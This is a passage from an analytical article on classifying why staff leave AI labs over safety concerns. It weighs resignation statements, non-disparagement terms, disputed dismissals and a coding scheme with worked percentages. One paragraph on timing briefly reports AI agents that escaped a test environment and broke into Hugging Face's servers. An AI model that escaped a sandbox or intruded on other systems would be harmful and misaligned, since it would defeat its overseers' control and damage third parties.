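| Other staff | Jacob Coxon, Shaya Zarkesh | Harsh Mehta |

Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the evaluator METR, and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that AI companies were on course to impose "an unprecedented level of risk on society". Coxon, who worked on making models more capable rather than on safety, cited the risk of human extinction. Zarkesh led a team at Anthropic that built research infrastructure. Vallone led OpenAI's research on how a chatbot should respond to users in mental distress,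 then moved to Anthropic. Mehta, who worked in research and development at Anthropic, left to "start something new".

Counting exits by safety staff gives two people, Benton and Vallone, while counting safety-motivated exits gives three: Benton, Coxon and Zarkesh. Only Benton is in both counts. Without Zarkesh, both totals would be two, even though the counts would still include different people.

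Vallone's place in the table is also provisional. The press reported no safety reason for the move, which doesn't mean there wasn't one.

### What people say when they leave

A person's own statement is the most direct evidence of why they left. Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He expressed the same fear of the AI race in an interview with TIME (Booth 2026, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*).

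David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety reports for twelve model releases, explained his resignation in The Atlantic in October 2026. According to Liu, he criticised a culture of constant sprinting that relied on fixing problems after they appeared. Other statements are harder to classify. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter, for example, described a world in peril from several crises, of which AI was only one.

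People's stated reasons for leaving are more credible when leaving costs them money. Coxon quit before any of his Anthropic equity had vested. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an exit agreement even though he stood to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Liu notes that he kept the equity, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. Accepting such a cost is good evidence that the concern was sincere, but weaker evidence that it was the only reason for leaving.

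Studies of ordinary workplaces suggest that the reasons people give when they leave are often unreliable. *A Study of Exit Interviews* (Zarandona and Camuso, 1985) compared what departing employees told their employer with what they said 18 months later. The share who blamed pay and benefits fell from 38% to 12%, while the share who blamed their supervisor rose from 4% to 24%. *Validity of Exit Interviews* (Lefkowitz and Katz, 1969) also found that people's reasons often changed between the interview and a later questionnaire.

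People who leave a job probably give a reason that offends nobody because they want a good reference. At an AI lab, some people who left over safety concerns would therefore cite something like "a new opportunity". Public resignation letters may have the opposite bias. Warning about AI can bring the writer attention and respect from people who hire for safety work, so some writers may overstate how much AI risk influenced their decision. Nobody appears to have compared AI researchers' public statements with what they told their employers privately, so the size of either bias is unknown.

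Some people also explain their exit only months later. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is dated 26 November, about three months after Zarkesh left Anthropic. Zarkesh writes of leaving partly because of lost confidence that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. After leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people working on AI safety and journalists, and gained "much more conviction" about some of the original doubts. The letter therefore combines the reasons for leaving in August with Zarkesh's views as they stood in November. Zarkesh acknowledges this, but a shorter post could easily have presented the later views as the original motive.

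Benton had planned to write about the decision "at some point" but explained it after only two weeks, prompted by Coxon's resignation. One famous exit can therefore raise the number of exits with a known safety motive without causing anyone else to leave. Comparisons between September 2026 and earlier months would need to allow for this.

### Silence and OpenAI's exit terms

Many people give no reason for leaving. Until May 2024, staff leaving OpenAI could have a large financial reason to stay silent. Much of their pay came as equity, and under their hiring paperwork they would lose even vested equity unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. The release OpenAI then offered them included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and a ban on revealing that the promise existed.

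Vox published the terms that month. OpenAI responded that it would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, released most of them from the promise, and removed the promise from its standard exit papers.

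William Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team on 15 February 2024, before any of this became public. He posted a note that described his work but not why he was leaving, and answered "no comment" when someone asked. In August, after OpenAI had dropped the terms, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in their letter to a California state senator that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. Someone classifying Saunders's exit in February should have recorded the reason as unknown and updated it in August.

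How much silence reveals depends on how many people would have stayed silent anyway. Let *p* be the share of leavers with a safety motive, *q* the chance that one of them gives no reason, and *s* the chance that any other leaver gives no reason. Then

share of silent leavers with a safety motive = pq ÷ [pq + (1 − p)s]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of leavers have a safety motive and 90% of the others don't say why they left. If 30% of the safety-motivated leavers also stay silent, then 18% of the silent group left over safety, so silence is fairly good evidence of another motive. If a non-disparagement promise raises that 30% to 80%, then 37% of the silent group left over safety. This is almost the same as the 40% among all leavers, so silence under such a promise is almost no evidence either way.

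Praise from departing staff is also hard to interpret when criticism could have been costly. Ilya Sutskever's warm farewell came days before OpenAI changed its non-disparagement policy, and the only reason it gave for his departure was a project that was personally meaningful to him. The project was a company called Safe Superintelligence. Its name suggests that safety mattered to his decision, and the farewell can't be used as evidence against that. Cullen O'Keefe, who left a month earlier, stated publicly that he was under no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI, which makes it easier to interpret whatever else he says or leaves out.

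### Where people go next

A person's next job can support or weaken the reasons they gave for leaving. Benton left Anthropic while it was preparing to go public and joined METR, a nonprofit with no shares to offer. That fits the reasons in Benton's post, where Benton wrote that part of the new job would be to make the frontier of AI more visible to people outside the companies.

Moves between rival labs are much less informative about why people left. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in protest and joined Anthropic within weeks to continue what he called "the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024). John Schulman made the same move in August 2024, also to work on alignment, but wrote that a lack of support for that research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

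Vallone followed them to Anthropic in January 2026 and reports to Leike. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* describes Vallone's three years at OpenAI, which included founding a research team called Model Policy. Field (2026), in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, quotes Vallone on the difficulty of the mental health research. Neither report gives a reason for the move. Classifying the three by destination alone would group them together, although Leike left in protest, Schulman denied doing so and Vallone gave no public reason.

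Safety researchers may move to Anthropic for financial reasons as well as for its reputation for caution. Axios reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission. Some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a public offering. Others thought their skills would lose value as AI took over more of the work of building models, which gave them a reason to take the best offer soon.

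A person's second departure can also change how the first one looks. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on Superalignment, and joined Anthropic in 2024, which looked like choosing the safer company. He later left Anthropic too. According to Liu, he told New York Magazine that OpenAI justified building stronger AI by its benefits, and Anthropic by the wickedness of its competitors.

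### Timing and the events that set off a resignation

Exits often follow some event closely, and it is natural to assume that the event was the reason. Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell (1994) examined this link in *An Alternative Approach*, which set out what they called the unfolding model of turnover. They argued that many people quit after a "shock", an event that makes them stop and think about whether to stay. The shock can be good or bad, and need not have anything to do with the employer. Their model has four main routes out of a job:

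| What happens | An example |
|---|---|
| A shock sets off a plan the person already had | Someone has decided in advance to quit if the lab breaks a particular promise |
| A shock conflicts with the person's values, and they leave without looking for another job | Coxon |
| A shock, often a job offer, leads the person to compare alternatives | A researcher whom a rival lab recruits |
| Dissatisfaction builds up without any shock | Zarkesh |

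The examples are not from Lee and Mitchell, whose later tests used nurses and accountants. They and their colleagues studied 229 people who had left large accounting firms and could match more than 90% of the exits to one of the routes.

The shock in Coxon's case was a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year's plans. He told New York Magazine that he decided to leave after it, Liu reports. Some of those involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time, let alone international cooperation. Coxon planned to stop taking part, resign and tell people, and he had no idea what came after that.

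Outsiders could not have seen that conversation, so anyone matching departures to events by date would have chosen a public event, such as the break-in OpenAI revealed in July. Its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its investigation in late August, at about the time Benton and Zarkesh left Anthropic, so the dates alone would have suggested the same trigger for both departures. Benton does cite the break-in as a reason for concern, along with incidents involving Anthropic's models, but Zarkesh writes of a gradual discomfort with Anthropic's reluctance to make decisions that might put it behind its rivals.

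A shock may also explain only the timing of a departure. Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's departure was the last straw for Leike, who said in his own statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time". The disagreement was the motive, and Leike might have resigned over it a few months later if Sutskever had stayed.

### When the employer disagrees

Employers' own records are not a reliable check on why people leave. In *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, Michael Campion (1991) compared personnel records with surveys of former employees and their supervisors, and found that these sources often gave different reasons. He also argued that dividing exits into voluntary and involuntary was too crude. Even full access to a lab's files would therefore leave some motives uncertain.

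Labs rarely discuss in public why individuals leave. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about Coxon's resignation (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). According to So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Amodei said in a television interview later that month that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concern about Anthropic, and Coxon rejected that description almost at once. So8res is a critic of the company, but Coxon's original post had criticised Anthropic by name. The dispute doesn't affect how to classify the exit, because Coxon left over AI risk in both versions.

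The three dismissals at OpenAI around the start of October 2026 are harder to interpret. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

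The three gave a different account in a joint letter and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate. He had been METR's technical contact and wrote that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's latest model to The Information. OpenAI repeatedly rejected their account, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

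Outsiders can't settle this without evidence that OpenAI has kept private. The definition of a safety-motivated exit is also hard to apply to dismissals, because the person leaving did not make the decision. The exits count as safety-motivated if the three are right that OpenAI removed them over their concern about risk, but not if OpenAI's account is right. The answer could differ from person to person, because the company apparently gave Korbak and Wang different reasons.

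### Several reasons at once

New York Magazine's October 2026 interviews with eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind record varied reasons for leaving, including fear of losing control of the technology, objections to military work, and a belief that research on unemployment would go better outside a company. The first is plainly a concern about AI risk, but whether the others count depends on how broadly a study defines risk. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, told the magazine that debates about safety tend to focus on either present harms, such as bias, or human extinction, and neglect the economic disruption in between. A study that treated job losses as a risk would count more exits as safety-motivated than one limited to catastrophes.

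The interviews can't show how common each reason is, because they covered only eight people, all willing to talk to a magazine about whether their employer might cause a global catastrophe.

Lilian Weng's case shows that a single stated reason can mislead. She left OpenAI in November 2024, after building its safety team, and said that after seven years she was ready for something new. She then cofounded Thinking Machines Lab. According to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, she stepped down from that company in July 2026 because stress and illness had become too much. A day later, OpenAI confirmed that she would return and work on AI that helps build better AI.

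The health reason and the new job are compatible. Axios reported that being a cofounder had taken a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused role. But someone who had recorded only "health" as her reason for leaving would have expected her to take a break.

Weng's return also makes it less likely that she had a hidden safety motive for leaving in 2024. In the post, Benton treats self-improving AI as a central danger, and someone who had left OpenAI over that danger would be unlikely to come back to work on such AI. A hidden motive is still possible, because Weng could have changed her mind in the 20 months between.

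### A coding scheme with an "unknown" class

A study of motives needs rules that two people could apply separately and get mostly the same answers. The following would be a reasonable start:

- Code an exit as **safety-motivated** if the person gives concern about AI risk, or the lab's handling of it, as a reason for leaving and does not give another reason more weight.
- Code it as **other** if the person gives a different reason and was free, as far as anyone knows, to criticise the lab.
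- Code it as **unknown** if the person gave no reason, praised the lab while a non-disparagement promise may have applied, or disputes the employer's reason for dismissing them.

Coders should record where each person went and when they left, but should not use either to classify the reason for leaving, because Leike and Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for different reasons. Coders should also record the date of each person's statement and review the classification after a year.

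The scheme gives these results for 15 of the exits described above. Weng's entry is for her exit from OpenAI in 2024.

| Code | Safety staff | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-motivated | Benton, Kokotajlo, Leike, Robinson, Saunders | Coxon, Zarkesh |
| Other | Schulman, Weng | Mehta |
| Unknown | Balesni, Korbak, Sutskever, Vallone, Wang | |

Zarkesh's case is the least certain of the seven safety-motivated ones, because the letter includes the words "in part". The three people coded as "other" may have been polite rather than frank, but reclassifying them without evidence would defeat the purpose of having rules.

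The share of safety-motivated exits depends heavily on the five unknowns:

| Assumption about the unknowns | Safety-motivated exits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five had other reasons | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| Only Sutskever and Vallone left over safety | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Only the three dismissals were over safety | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| All five exits were over safety | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Leave the unknowns out | 7 of 10 | 70% |

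Leaving out the unknowns assumes they have the same mix of motives as the known cases, which seems unlikely because three of the five come from one dispute. Those three will probably all be classified the same way, so a single document from OpenAI's investigation could shift the result by 20 percentage points.

For the 12 safety staff alone, the range is 42% to 83%. Coding each of the 15 exits within a month of the departure would have given a range of 33% to 80%, because Saunders and Zarkesh had not yet explained why they left.

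These percentages don't estimate the share of all exits that are safety-motivated, because most of the 15 people are well known partly for what they said about leaving. A full list of exits would include many more people whose reasons are unknown. For example, OpenAI's AGI safety group had 14 exits in 2024. If Kokotajlo, Leike, Saunders and Schulman are all among them, three exits were safety-motivated and one had another reason. Until someone classifies the other ten, the safety-motivated share could be anywhere from 21% to 93%. The excess fraction for these exits, 73%, can't narrow that range because it doesn't measure motives.

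A researcher could send those ten people a short confidential questionnaire that lets them give more than one reason for leaving and say whether any agreement still limits what they can reveal. If seven gave clear answers, the gap between the lowest and highest possible shares would shrink from 71 percentage points to 21.
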